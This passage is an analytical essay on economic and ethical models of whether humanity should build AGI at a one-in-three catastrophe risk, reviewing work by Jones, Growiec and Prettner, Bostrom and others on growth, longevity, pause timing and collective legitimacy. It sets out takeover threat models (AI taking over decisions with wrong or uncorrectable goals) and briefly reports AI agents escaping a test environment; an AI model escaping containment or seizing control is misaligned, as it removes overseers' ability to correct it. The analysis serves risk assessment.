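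This is because ordinary growth would eventually provide most of what AGI offers. After a century of 2% growth, consumption would be more than seven times today's, and utility would be nearly 6.9 out of a possible 7. For someone who cares about the next thousand years as much as the next ten, AGI would only bring that future forward, while extinction would destroy it. Jones finds that the effect reverses if AGI also lengthens lives, which the next section covers.

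With logarithmic utility, a planner who cares more about the future can accept a higher risk of catastrophe. If AGI raised growth from 2% to 10% forever, a planner who barely discounted the future would accept a risk of up to 80%. Growiec and Prettner find the same pattern with 30% growth, where the planner accepts a 34% risk at a discount rate of 5% and an 88% risk at 0.2%.

But this depends on growth staying fast for ever. At 10% a year, consumption would multiply by about 10⁴³ in a thousand years. If growth instead returns to 2% after 40 years, when consumption has risen 55-fold, a planner with logarithmic utility and a 2% discount rate accepts a risk of up to 24%. At a discount rate of 0.2% the limit is 16%, and it approaches zero as the rate falls further. Caring about future generations therefore supports the gamble only if AGI speeds up growth permanently and people never stop benefiting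 from getting richer.

### One extinction or many deaths

Growiec and Prettner question Jones's assumption that a 10% chance of extinction is no worse than the certain death of 10% of people. Someone who dies can leave children behind, but extinction leaves no descendants, so people may reasonably accept a larger risk of their own death than of human extinction. They cite Arthur Robson and Larry Samuelson, who argue that evolution should have made us more averse to risks that strike everyone together than to risks that each person faces separately.

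Growiec and Prettner then allow for this aversion by raising the discount rate, but this barely changes the immediate risk their planner accepts. At a gamma of 1.5 and 30% growth, that risk is 0.280% with a discount rate of 3% and 0.278% with a rate of 5%. A more direct approach is to make each additional person add less to the total value. If the value of a population rose with its square root, for example, a certain loss of 10% of people would reduce the total by 5%, while a 10% chance of extinction would reduce the expected total by 10%. harsimony tests such changes in a version of Jones's model where AI brings infinite consumption and population growth rises from 1% to 2% a year. The planner accepts a 52% risk if every person adds the same amount, 36% if the value of a population is logarithmic in its size, and 8% if it is more sharply curved.

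The utility assigned to extinction also matters, but less than gamma does. If extinction has a utility of −6 instead of 0, today's people have twice as much to lose. With logarithmic utility and 10% growth, the highest acceptable risk then falls from 36% to 24%. With a gamma of 2, it falls from about 5% to about 3%.

Someone who favours building could also argue that extinction is the fairer of Jones's two cases. In one, 10% of people are certain to die so that the others can be rich, whereas in the other, a 10% risk of extinction falls on everyone equally. That is a good argument for people who care only about how risks fall on those now alive, but it won't persuade anyone who also values what the survivors in the first case would carry on.

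### Dangers that come later

In Jones's second model, the danger comes at once and then passes. Growiec and Prettner think a catastrophe could also come decades after AI has taken over the important decisions. They divide the future into four questions. Does AI that can do all economically valuable work arrive? If so, does it take over decisions from people? If it takes over, are its goals wrong from the start? If they are right at first, can people still correct them later? With probabilities p₁ to p₄ for AI arriving, taking over, having the wrong goals and being impossible to correct, the chance of catastrophe is

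p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄.

If each probability is one half, the total is 19%. If AI doesn't arrive, it poses no danger, but growth doesn't accelerate much either. If it arrives and people stay in charge, growth is faster but does not explode.

They describe five ways for a takeover to end badly. The AI may not value human survival at all. It may pursue too narrow a version of what people want, leaving out something essential such as fresh water. It may pursue too broad a version that includes something lethal. Rapid growth may have side effects, such as pollution or a loss of human purpose, that build up unnoticed. Or the AI may stop working after people have forgotten how to live without it.

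Growiec and Prettner then calculate how much risk a planner would tolerate. They try gammas of 0.7, 1, 1.5 and 2, discount rates from 0.2% to 5%, and growth rates with AI from 5% to 40%, against 1.75% without it. The table gives results for a discount rate of 3%. The last column shows how far off extinction would have to be, if it were certain, for the planner to prefer going ahead.

| Gamma | Highest immediate risk, 10% growth | Highest immediate risk, 30% growth | Earliest acceptable date for certain extinction, 30% growth |
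|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | Anything short of certainty | Anything short of certainty | 20 years |
| 1 | 20% | 45% | 42 years |
| 1.5 | 0.18% | 0.28% | 196 years |
| 2 | 0.0009% | 0.0012% | 379 years |

In the paper's preferred case, with a gamma of 1.5 and 30% growth, the planner goes ahead only if the immediate risk is below 0.28%. If the immediate risk is tiny but the AI might prove impossible to correct and cause extinction after 50 years, the planner goes ahead only if the chance of that is below 1.2%. If the yearly risk keeps rising as the economy grows, the planner never goes ahead.

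The 0.28% is probably much too low, partly because of how Growiec and Prettner measure consumption. Their results imply that a year of life today is worth about 430 years of consumption when gamma is 1.5. For an American, that is about $17 million for each year of life, compared with the $250,000 implied by the figures American agencies use. If a year of life is worth six years of consumption, as Jones assumes, and everything else stays the same, the 0.28% becomes about 16%. A delegate who favours building could fairly make this correction, but 16% is still only about half of one in three, and it depends on growth of 30% a year.

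### Will growth be that fast?

How much the growth forecast matters depends on gamma. The next table shows the highest one-time risk worth taking in Jones's second model, assuming 2% growth without AI and a 2% discount rate.

| Yearly growth with AGI | Logarithmic utility | Gamma of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 7% | 1.5% |
| 5% | 18% | 3% |
| 10% | 36% | 5% |
| 30% | 67% | 6% |

If gamma, the coefficient of relative risk aversion, is 2, no growth forecast can justify a one-in-three risk of catastrophe. With logarithmic utility (a gamma of 1), the risk is justified only if AGI permanently produces economic growth of at least 9% a year.

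No country that already had the best technology has grown this fast. China's economy grew by nearly 10% a year for three decades after 1978, but it was largely catching up with richer countries. In the standard theory that Jones uses, the United States would need its number of researchers to grow at least five times as fast as it does now to achieve such growth. Recent forecasts that assume only limited uses of AI are much lower. Growiec and Prettner cite Daron Acemoglu's 2025 estimate of a small to moderate effect, and an OECD forecast from the same year in which growth stagnates for the rest of the century if AI doesn't transform the economy.

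Optimists reply that these forecasts overlook that people could add computers running AGI much faster than they can add human researchers. Growiec and Prettner estimate that once machines can do every task, output could grow by 20% to 30% a year, as fast as computing power has under Moore's law. The forum post *ai risks are not fundamentally unique* argues that AI able to replace human labour would raise growth at least tenfold, and compares pausing it to pausing electricity in 1880. When Growiec and Prettner wrote, the median forecast on the prediction site Metaculus was that such AI would arrive in 2032. Even if it arrives that early, the weak links Jones describes could still hold back growth.

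The theory behind the fast forecasts also makes the gamble worse. Growiec and Prettner argue that slow human decisions would hold back a fully automated economy, so explosive growth requires people to hand over the decisions, including political and military ones. If they are right, the delegates can't count on the fastest growth without the loss of control that creates the danger. Jones also thinks AI is most likely to be dangerous in the world where it brings huge gains. Supporters could answer that 10% growth does not need a full takeover by AI, since shareholders keep control of companies whose daily decisions they never see. But shareholders can replace managers, and delegates would need good evidence that people could replace an AGI.

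### Waiting and paying for safety

The argument for the gamble compares building now with never building. The delegates could also wait, and according to the models they would lose very little by doing so. Even the planner most in favour of the gamble, with logarithmic utility, 10% growth for ever and a 2% discount rate, should wait a year if that would lower the risk from today's 33.3% to 33.2%. Waiting gives up some growth but avoids any risk of an AGI catastrophe during that year. This calculation leaves out people who would die during the wait and whom AGI might have saved. The next section discusses them.

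Houlden's results are less favourable to a delay, because the planner starts from a much smaller danger. With AI, the economy grows by 30% a year and the yearly risk is 1%. A six-month pause lowers that risk to 0.95% or 0.9%. At best, the pause raises the expected value of the future by 3.27%. In most of Houlden's cases, it lowers that value by around 0.4% because it delays the growth. The pause helps only when utility is not very curved and either the discount rate is low or the pause has the larger effect on risk. Planners with more curved utility would run the AI only briefly, so they probably have less risk to remove. In a further exercise, the yearly risk falls by 10% for each year of pause, so five years cut it from 1% to 0.6%, and thirteen years to 0.27%. Houlden later reported an error in the code for that exercise and said that, in the corrected version, some pause is best in more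 cases.

Houlden points out that time alone does not make AI safer. Somebody has to pay for safety work, and Jones calculates how much to spend, using a gamma of 2. His rule multiplies the effectiveness of the spending, the size of the risk, and the value people place on the rest of their lives. With cautious guesses, a 1% rise in spending lowers the risk by 0.01% of its level, the risk is 1%, and the rest of a life is worth 180 years of consumption. Multiplying these gives 1.8%, so it could be right to spend that share of output.

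Jones's main calculation gives a much higher figure. He assumes that there is a 1% chance of extinction about ten years from now, that unlimited money could remove at most half of that risk, and that spending a whole year's output would remove half of the removable part. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of output every year for ten years, which lowers the risk only to 0.67%. The best amount falls to 8.3% if the risk starts at 0.5%, and to zero if it starts at 0.1%. Counting one future generation the size of today's population raises the 15.8% figure to 29.5%. Jones does not claim to know the exact number, but Stanford GSB (2026) quotes him as saying it is "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

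These calculations concern risks of around 1%. For a one-in-three risk, the same formulas would imply spending about half of all output on reducing it, every year for a decade. The risk would still be 17% afterwards, because the calculations assume that spending can remove only half of it.

Growiec and Prettner ask how much consumption people would give up to remove the risk completely. They assume logarithmic utility to keep the estimate low, because a planner with a gamma above 1 would either not build at all or give up almost all consumption to avoid the risk. With 30% growth and a 3% discount rate, the planner would permanently give up 87.5% of consumption to avoid a 10% chance of immediate extinction. At that growth rate, the sacrifice delays reaching any given level of consumption by about seven years. To avoid a 1% chance of immediate extinction and a further 1% chance after 50 years,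 the planner would give up at least 10% in every case they tried.

The same planner would accept a 45% risk if the only alternative were to do without AGI. The two answers are consistent because success is valuable enough to justify both a large gamble and a large payment to reduce the risk. But a delegate who uses logarithmic utility to justify a one-in-three risk should be at least as willing to pay for safety first.

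The strongest reply from those who would accept the risk is that nobody knows whether spending on safety would reduce it. Both calculations depend on assumptions about how well such spending works, and in some of Jones's simulations it was best to spend nothing. Safety researchers may also need more capable systems to study. These are reasons to spend first on finding out what works, and perhaps to build some systems beyond today's, but not to build AGI while the risk is still one in three.

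### When standing still is dangerous too

Most of these models treat a world without AGI as safe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, object that dangerous technologies such as nuclear weapons already exist, so stagnation has its own risks. They argue that technological progress can reduce total risk by bringing protective inventions sooner and by making people richer, and so more willing to pay for safety. They expect risk to rise at first and then fall as people get richer, as pollution often does. The growth rate that minimises total risk is therefore usually above zero and may be high.

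Suppose humanity must pass through a dangerous period that lasts 200 years at today's rate of progress, with a 0.1% chance of extinction each year. The total risk is 18%. If progress were twice as fast, the period would last 100 years and the total risk would be under 10%.

This argument works for dangers that grow with the time people spend exposed to them, but not for a danger that comes from taking a particular step, since taking the step sooner does not make it safer. In the 2024 version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner allow that acceleration can raise total risk if it adds to the danger directly, or if policy fails badly enough. The forum post *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* expresses doubt that the argument holds if the peak of the danger is very high, as it might be with AGI, and suggests spending more on safety without speeding up growth.

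The researcher Carl Shulman raised another problem with an earlier version, according to a comment on the forum thread *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*. The model treats safety policy as a single decision by all humanity, weighing consumption against danger, but competing companies and governments don't decide like that. A UN vote might bring the world closer to the model if it could stop the competitors as well as let them go ahead.

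Other extinction risks can justify building AGI before it is perfectly safe. Suppose everything other than AGI has a 0.1% chance of causing extinction each year, and each year of safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk from AGI. Humanity is then most likely to survive if it waits until the risk from AGI has fallen to about 1%. Starting from one in three, that takes about 35 years and gives a survival chance of about 96%, against 67% if people build at once. Building at a one-in-three risk would be the safest choice only if the other dangers had at least a 5% chance of causing extinction each year. At 5%, humanity would have an even chance of dying out within 14 years without AGI.

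## The argument from longer lives

Waiting also does harm unrelated to extinction, because people whom AGI might have cured die in the meantime. A delegate could argue for building AGI on this ground alone, without forecasting growth.

### Years in exchange for years

This argument is stronger than the one from growth because, as Jones writes, reductions in mortality are "in the same units" as extinction risk. A person's chance of being alive next year depends only on the sum of mortality and extinction risk, so a planner can trade one directly against the other. With a gamma of 2, no amount of wealth can lift a year's utility from 6 to more than 7, but living a year longer adds a whole year's utility, even for someone who already has everything money can buy.

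In his second model, 1% of people die each year without AI, which implies a life expectancy of 100 years. He supposes that AI halves the death rate, so people live 200 years on average. The table shows the highest one-time risk of extinction worth taking in each case.

| Gamma | 10% growth, death rate unchanged | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|
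| 1.01 (almost logarithmic) | 35% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 27% |

With a gamma of 2 or 3, nearly all the increase comes from the longer lives. At a gamma of 2, the planner would accept a risk of about 26% even if AI did not raise growth.

Jones's planner discounts the future by 1% a year, and 1% of people die each year, so each year of a permanent benefit counts for 2% less than the year before. The whole benefit is then worth 1/0.02, or 50, years at full value. If the death rate halves, each year counts for only 1.5% less, and the total rises to 67. The planner can therefore accept a one-in-four chance of losing everything and still expect 50. Gamma does not appear in this calculation, so a ceiling on the value of consumption does not weaken it.

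A one-in-three risk is still slightly too high for this planner. With a gamma of 2, it would be worth taking only if AI cut the death rate by about 60%, which would raise life expectancy to around 240 years. If nobody ever died of ordinary causes again, the planner would accept a risk of up to 53%.

The cutoff rises above 90% if the planner gives more weight to the future. Jones lowers the discount rate until, after allowing for births and deaths, the future loses 0.55% of its value each year without AI and only 0.05% with it. The future without AI is then worth about 180 years, and the future with AI 2,000. A 9% chance of the future with AI is therefore as good as the certainty of the future without it, so the planner accepts a risk of up to 91%. In the growth argument, by contrast, giving more weight to the future made a planner with a gamma of 2 more cautious.

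Much of that gain goes to people who are not yet alive. Jones keeps the birth rate fixed, so when fewer people die, the population grows faster forever. He also gives an example without this effect, in which the same number of people are born each year but live twice as long. A planner who does not discount the future would then accept a risk of up to 50%. But in that example, doubling the number of births would add as much welfare as doubling lifespans, without any risk of extinction. A delegate who wants to save people now dying therefore needs a different argument, based on the benefit to those people.

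### Forty years or 1,400

In his paper on the timing of superintelligence, Bostrom makes this argument from a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. He estimates that they have 40 years left on average, roughly world life expectancy (73) minus the median age (a little over 30). If superintelligence could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% of people would die each year, mostly from accidents and other outside causes. At that rate people would live another 1,400 years on average.

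Suppose the only choice is between launching superintelligence now and never launching it, and a launch has a probability x of killing everyone. Launching lengthens the average person's expected life if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true whenever x is below 97%. If life afterwards were also twice as good, the cutoff would be 98.6%.

The argument can support a risk of up to one in three without assuming 1,400 years of life. If success added only 20 years, people would have 60 left instead of 40, and (1 − x) × 60 is more than 40 whenever the risk x is below one third. A delegate could therefore defend a one-in-three risk without promising immortality or a 55-fold rise in income. But world life expectancy has risen by roughly 20 years since the 1960s, which suggests that medicine might provide much of the gain without AGI.

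### Launching now or later

People could also launch later, at a lower risk. In Bostrom's first timing model, safety work removes a fixed share of the remaining risk each year. Meanwhile, one person in 40 dies each year and misses the long life that a successful launch would bring.

Take a risk of one in three, and suppose a year's work removes a tenth of it. The risk falls to 30%, so the chance of success rises from 66.7% to 70%, which is 5% more than before. The wait costs 2.5% of the people who could have benefited, so it is worthwhile. When the risk has fallen to about 19%, a further year gains slightly less than it costs, and it is time to launch. The formula for the best wait is

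t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)],

where p₀ is the risk today, r is the rate at which it falls, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. The table applies his formulas to a starting risk of one in three, first with all years counting equally and then with a discount rate of 3%.

| Risk removed each year | Best wait, no discounting | Risk at launch | Best wait, 3% discounting | Risk at launch |
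|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 33% | None | 33% |
| 5% | 11 months | 32% | 7 years | 23% |
| 10% | 5.5 years | 19% | 7.5 years | 15% |
| 50% | 3.3 years | 3% | 3.4 years | 3% |

This model therefore supports building at once only if safety work removes less than about 5% of the risk each year, or less than 2% with discounting. If safety work removes more, the same concern for people now alive is a reason to wait.

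Discounting matters because most of the 1,400 years are far away. At a discount rate of 3% a year, the 1,400 years are worth about 33 years today, and the ordinary 40 years are worth 18. If the choice is between launching now and never launching, the highest acceptable risk of catastrophe then falls from 97% to 44%.

Bostrom also considers how good the extra years would be, and whether people value each one as much as the one before. He notes that few people would toss a coin to decide between doubling their remaining years and dying at once. He models this reluctance with a gamma for years of life, separate from the one for consumption, and uses a value of 0.26 from health economics. This adjustment alone would lower the cutoff for a gain of 20 years from one in three to about 26%.

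Some of these changes lengthen the best wait and others shorten it. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, the best wait is 9.4 years in the basic model and 11.3 with discounting. It drops to 6.7 if life after the launch is also twice as good, and rises again to 8.4 if extra years have diminishing value. Making life after the launch a thousand times better would hardly change the best wait further, because nobody enjoys those years unless the launch succeeds.

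All these waits are probably too short. The models use a death rate of 2.5% a year, which gives someone with a constant risk of death an average of 40 more years. That would mean over 200 million deaths a year. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 a day comes to 62 million, or about 0.8% of the population, because most people with 40 years left are in little danger of dying soon. With the actual rate, the best wait in the 10% row without discounting is around 16 years instead of 5.5, and the risk at launch is about 6%. The death rate would rise as today's population aged, shortening the wait to perhaps 13 years. This correction weakens the case for hurrying, though 60 million deaths a year are still a heavy loss.

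### Why the pause comes last

Bostrom's more detailed models divide the future at the point when AGI first exists but nobody has deployed it widely. Until then, safety researchers can study only weaker systems, but afterwards they can test the AGI itself and use its abilities in their work. He therefore assumes that once AGI exists, safety improves by 70% a year for the first few months and 25% a year for the following year, and that progress then slows to 5% or 10% a year and finally to 2%.

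If AGI already exists and safety progress slows to 5% a year, the best pause is about 16 months for any starting risk between 20% and 50%. By then safety work has roughly halved the risk, so a one-in-three risk would have fallen to about 17%. Each further year reduces the risk too little to make up for that year's deaths. If AGI is five years away and safety work removes 5% of the risk each year until then, it is better to skip the five years, build AGI at once and then pause for the same 16 months, a policy Bostrom summarises as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

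Tests could improve on a fixed pause. In another version, the initial risk is unknown and could be anywhere from 1% to 99%. Researchers run a new test each time they have cut the risk by a fifth, and a dangerous system is more likely to fail. In one scenario, using the tests lengthens the average wait from 3.9 years to 5.1 and lowers the average risk at launch from 23% to 21%. In another, it shortens the wait by two years but slightly raises the risk. The gains are modest because the tests are infrequent and do not reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one.

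The case for hurrying and then stopping depends on the first few months being so productive. It also assumes that an AGI is harmless until someone deploys it. OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment in July 2026, and a much more capable system might escape before its makers finish testing it. A reader on the forum where Bostrom posted the paper compared the policy to driving at a cliff and pulling the handbrake at the last second.

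The pause would also need someone able to impose it. Bostrom thinks the leading developer is at most a few months ahead of its rivals, so it would lose its lead if it stopped for 16 months and they did not. He warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good, for instance by pushing the work into secret programmes or becoming a permanent ban. That risk is a reason to design the pause carefully and to want a body that can bind all the developers.

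### One gamble or billions of deaths

In a footnote, Bostrom says that his risk figure can also stand for the expected share of humanity that a launch would kill. A commenter on the forum pointed out that if a 97% chance of everybody dying is worth taking, then so is killing 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years. At a one-in-three risk, the model would justify killing 2.7 billion people chosen by lot, which most people would find horrifying.

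Bostrom replied that the simplest model shows only that a launch would raise life expectancy, not that a 97% risk is acceptable. He added that killing people in a lottery may be wrong in a way that letting technology advance is not, even if the expected results are the same. The lottery would also leave some people with 1,400 years and others with none, which matters to anyone who cares about equal outcomes.

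These are good reasons to think the lottery worse, but the commenter was pointing to a way in which the gamble is worse. The lottery would leave billions of people to have children and carry on what others had begun, while a failed launch would leave nobody. Someone who gives even slight weight to humanity's survival should therefore think the gamble worse in that respect. Neither this model nor Jones's can account for the difference.

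The models also treat death as the worst possible outcome. Bostrom suggests that the tolerable chance of a superintelligence with the wrong goals might be as high as 100%, since such a system might not kill everyone. Several commenters replied that survivors could end up in permanent servitude, either to the machine or to whoever controlled it. These models would count a future in which everyone lived for centuries as a success even if people had no power over their own lives, which would be a catastrophe.

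### Leaving out future people

The longest exchange was about the objection that the person-affecting view ignores everyone not yet born. One commenter compared the view to asking what someone should do if they don't want to die and are indifferent to killing others. The commenter said that, under this view, any earlier generation should have gambled everything on a slim chance of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago.

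Bostrom said he would not argue that the person-affecting view is the right one overall. He sees it as one element of a more complicated ethics and thinks it useful to work out what each element implies. His own earlier papers instead counted all possible future generations. He also argued that governments come closer to serving their living citizens than to weighing everyone who might exist in future ages. They spend far more on services for the living than on storing nuclear waste safely, and they often leave their successors in debt.

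The commenter accepted that people care less about future generations, but pointed out that they may still care somewhat. Another reader tested how much this matters by adding a willingness to sacrifice some life expectancy to the basic timing model. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, purely selfish people should wait eight months, and they can expect 1,120 more years of life. If they would give up a tenth of those years for future generations, they should wait 11 years, by which time the risk is about 6%, and they can still expect 1,008 years. If they would give up half, they should wait at least 28 years in every case that Bostrom's main table covers.

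The test is crude because it fixes the size of the sacrifice without considering the benefit. If safety work achieved nothing, people would give up the years for nothing. But the test does show that the case for an early launch depends on leaving future people out entirely, since living 1,000 years instead of 1,100 is a small sacrifice.

In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects to Bostrom's choice of topic as well as to the view. He thinks explicitly restricting the analysis to existing people lets Bostrom publish an argument for speed and then, if criticised, say he only calculated where one assumption leads. Bostrom has postponed the analysis that includes future generations, and Häggström points out that a misaligned superintelligence might arrive first. Häggström has nightmares about Bostrom's paper reaching policymakers.

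Bostrom says that the analysis supports no particular policy by itself, and he conceded on the forum that people would plausibly quote it out of context. Philosophers often work out what an assumption implies, and there is nothing wrong with that. Häggström's complaint has more force against the paper's abstract and conclusion, which recommend surgery as the right comparison for superintelligence and end with a practical slogan. A delegate who read only those sections could easily miss how much the restriction matters.

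### Would the extra years arrive?

The 1,400-year figure is an assumption. IBTimes UK's *Former Oxford Philosopher Nick Bostrom Says AI Superintelligence Could Extend Human Lifespans* (2026) reports that in an interview that November, Bostrom called 1,200 to 1,400 years perhaps "a quite conservative lower bound". It notes that neither the interview nor the paper offers clinical evidence that people could live that long. When a commenter on the forum said the number seemed arbitrary, Bostrom agreed that it was somewhat so. He said he had picked it to show that life expectancy can rise even at high levels of risk, and advised readers not to dwell on exact figures.

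The timing matters more than the exact number, since 20 years would be enough for a one-in-three risk. In the models, the death rate falls as soon as a launch succeeds. But Bostrom doubts that systems just short of AGI would cut deaths quickly, because new treatments need long trials and then years to reach most of the world. Superintelligence might shorten the trials, but it would still have to make and deliver treatments for eight billion people. If that took ten years, the death rate would stay at today's level for that long after the launch. Waiting to launch would then do as much harm as in the models only if preparing beforehand could not shorten that delay.

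The models also use averages. If only 1.5% of people received the 1,400-year lives and the rest gained nothing, average remaining life would still rise from 40 years to 60, and the simple rule would permit a one-in-three risk for everyone. One commenter suggested that the treatments might reach only billionaires.

Bostrom allows that effective treatments for ageing, developed without AGI, would make a much longer wait sensible. If people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years, it might be best to launch AGI 50 years from now, since most of them could still expect to be alive then. A critic on the forum complained that he never estimates how likely this is, although he models the pace of safety work in great detail. Bostrom replied that progress against ageing has been slow so far, and that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up, which he counts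 as a further reason to hold any pause as late as possible. It is also a reason to use such AI on ageing first, since each success would reduce what people lose by waiting.

### What people want besides more years

The researcher Jan Kulveit objected that ordinary people want things that a count of life-years leaves out. They want their children to have happy lives and the world not to end, and some want to live in a world they understand. Bostrom answered that superintelligence could explain the world better than anyone does now, and that most people already use devices they do not understand. He left people's wish for the world not to end to a separate analysis of extinction risk.

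He thinks concern for children roughly cancels out, because some young people may want an early launch for their parents' sake, just as some grandparents may want to wait for their grandchildren's. Häggström replies that this covers only people alive today, and that he also cares about later generations. Concern for past generations doesn't offset this, because an early launch wouldn't help people who are already dead.

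It is unclear how strongly people feel about humanity's future. A commenter who supports faster development noted that birth rates are falling worldwide and that political debate is nearly always about the living. The commenter also cited a survey in which people did not rate human extinction as uniquely bad. But indifference to the distant future would not make people willing to risk their own lives, and the evidence that they want very long lives is weak too. Few people treat extreme longevity as a priority, and some regard the wish for it as a neurosis of the rich.

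A related objection concerns cryonics, the freezing of people who have just died in the hope that future doctors can revive them. Anyone who would accept a 97% chance of death for a small chance of living 1,400 years should be eager to try it, since it endangers nobody else. Hardly anyone signs up, although Bostrom thinks there is a reasonable chance that existing methods already preserve people well enough. He attributes the lack of interest partly to the interruption, which would cut people off from the life around them. A successful superintelligence would avoid this problem because friends and family would get the extra years too. People who refuse cryonics might therefore still want what AGI could offer, but their refusal suggests that they care about being with friends and family as well as living longer, and a catastrophe would deprive them of both.

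## Whether a favourable calculation gives anyone permission

A delegate who accepts the argument from growth or the argument from longer lives could combine it with the case for a collective decision:

1. Building AGI at a one-in-three risk of catastrophe has a higher expected welfare than not building it.
2. A legitimate body may do whatever has the highest expected welfare.
3. The UN is a legitimate body, or its members could make it one.
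4. So a UN vote to build AGI would make it permissible to go ahead.

The calculation and the vote seem to support each other. The calculation gives the delegates a reason to vote yes, and the vote means that a body with the right to decide acts on the calculation. The first and third steps are doubtful, but someone who accepts them still needs the second, the inference from a favourable total to a right to act.

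Legitimate bodies often decide by total benefit. A parliament may, for example, choose the motorway route with the greater benefits even if it is worse for some villages. But a greater total benefit does not always give a parliament permission to act. Healthy people can live with one kidney, and removing the other kills at most a few donors in every 10,000. A transplant can give a patient on dialysis about ten more years. If a parliament chose donors by lottery and operated on them by force, patients would gain far more years of life than donors lost. Hardly anyone thinks a parliament may do this, however fair its elections and however large the majority.

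A supporter of the vote could answer that the forced donors suffer for other people's benefit, whereas AGI would expose everyone to the same risk and could benefit everyone. This difference makes the gamble easier to defend than the lottery, but it concerns who is harmed and who benefits, which total welfare does not measure. The supporter could narrow the second step to say that a legitimate body may do whatever has the highest expected welfare as long as it wrongs nobody. This is much more plausible, but the calculation would no longer be enough to show that the gamble is permissible. The supporter would first have to show that it does not wrong the people who refused it.

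### Whose welfare, and whose caution?

The second step also assumes that there is one total to maximise. Bostrom writes about the best launch date as if somebody could set it, but he points out that nobody has full control and that people want different dates.

The best-known defence of a planner adding up people's welfare comes from the economist John Harsanyi. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Economics and Economic Justice* describes his 1955 theorem that if a planner maximises expected welfare and respects individual preferences about risky prospects, social welfare must be a weighted sum of individual utilities. The theorem does not determine the weights. Harsanyi also claimed that people who did not know their own place in society would maximise expected utility, but this does not settle the matter either, because very cautious people would look almost entirely at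 the worst position.

Jones finds that people who differ in risk aversion, as well as in income, will feel very differently about AI. The table shows the highest one-time risk of extinction that each of three people should accept under his second model, assuming that AGI would raise everyone's consumption growth from 2% to 10% a year.

| Consumption today | Gamma of 1 | Gamma of 2 | Gamma of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
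| Half the American average | 39% | 10% | 8% |
| American average | 36% | 5% | 2% |
| Twice the American average | 34% | 2.4% | 0.5% |

At these incomes, risk aversion matters more than wealth. If gamma, the measure of risk aversion, is 1, all three people should accept a one-in-three risk. If it is 2 or 3, none of them should. So an economist who chooses a single gamma for the model largely decides whose caution counts.

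A vote can also give a different answer from the total of everyone's expected utility. Suppose everyone consumes the American average, some people have a gamma of 1 and the rest have a gamma of 2, and an extra dollar today is worth the same to each of them. At a one-in-three risk, the first group gains a little from the gamble and the second loses a lot. Building would raise the total only if about 85% of people were in the first group, but 67% would be enough to approve it under a two-thirds rule. At a 20% risk, building would raise the total even if only 40% of people were in the first group, although a majority would vote no. These figures depend on how one person's utility is compared with another's, and Harsanyi's theorem does not settle which comparison is right. A delegate therefore cannot treat a majority vote as confirmation of the calculation, or rely on the calculation to predict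 the vote.

Age divides people in a similar way. If AGI would give each survivor twenty extra years, someone with nine years left should accept a risk of up to 69%, but someone with sixty years left should accept only 25%. On this calculation, a one-in-three risk is worth taking only for people with fewer than forty years left. By world averages, that includes most adults, but when children are counted, most people have more than forty years left. A referendum of self-interested adults could therefore approve a gamble that is against most people's interests.

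Giving extra weight to the worse off does not settle the matter, because people disagree about who they are. In one view Bostrom considers, they are the people with the fewest years left, so the old get more weight and the best launch date comes sooner. In another, a person who has reached about seventy has already had a full life, so the young get more weight and the best launch date moves significantly later. Bostrom rejects this second view, arguing that old age seems to offer little only because of illness and loneliness, which AGI might cure. He also cites a study in which more than two-thirds of hospital patients aged eighty and over would give up at most one month of a remaining year to spend the rest in excellent health.

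In the same study, the people who made decisions for these patients underestimated how much the patients wanted to keep their time. They had met the patients, whereas UN delegates would be using a formula to guess the wishes of billions of strangers. The finding supports Bostrom's claim that old people value more life, but it gives delegates a reason to ask people what they want before calculating their wishes for them.

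In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner think a handful of political leaders or heads of AI companies will probably make the decision about AGI. They think these people's public behaviour and careers suggest an exceptionally low aversion to existential risk, and that competition could also push them to gamble. Growiec and Prettner call letting so few people decide a dictatorial way of combining preferences. Humanity would then act as if it were much less cautious than the average person, or even as if it enjoyed risk.

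This is an impression from public appearances, since nobody has measured these people's gamma. But cautious people are probably uncommon among those who found companies to build something they think could kill everyone. A UN vote would take the decision away from company heads but leave it with political leaders, who instruct the delegates, and a ruler who had gambled successfully for power might be no more cautious than a founder.

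### Gains that could compensate people, and gains that do

Few policies benefit everyone, so economists needed a way to judge those that help some people and hurt others. In 1939 Nicholas Kaldor proposed that a change is an improvement if the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off. John Hicks asked instead whether the losers could have paid the winners to give up the change. Neither test requires anyone to pay. According to Feldman's *Kaldor-Hicks compensation*, Kaldor thought that whether to compensate the losers was a political question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that if the winners do not pay, the fact that they could have is "a meager consolation" to the losers.

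The tests also favour the rich, who can offer more money for what they want. If a billionaire would pay $100 million for a longer life, that cancels out the objections of 100,000 farmers who would each pay $1,000 to avoid the danger. The planner in the growth models avoids this bias by adding up utility instead of money, but does not compensate anyone either.

A promise to compensate the losers of the AGI gamble could be kept only if the gamble did not end in extinction, which would leave nobody to compensate. Paying people beforehand would not satisfy everyone either. In Jones's second model, someone with a gamma of 2 who consumes the American average would refuse a risk above about 7% even for infinite consumption. The winners could not compensate such people for a one-in-three risk, even in theory. If there are many of them, the gamble fails Kaldor's test as well as the stricter demand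 that the winners actually pay.

The growth models also do not guarantee that the gains will be shared. Like the estimates of longer lives, they use averages, but distribution matters even to a planner who cares only about total welfare. Suppose everyone starts with the same income, utility is logarithmic, and AGI immediately raises total consumption 55-fold. If everyone shares the increase equally, the planner should accept a risk of up to 40%. The limit falls to 28% if half the population takes the whole increase, and to under 10% if a tenth does. Growth on this scale therefore justifies a one-in-three risk only if the gains are widely shared.

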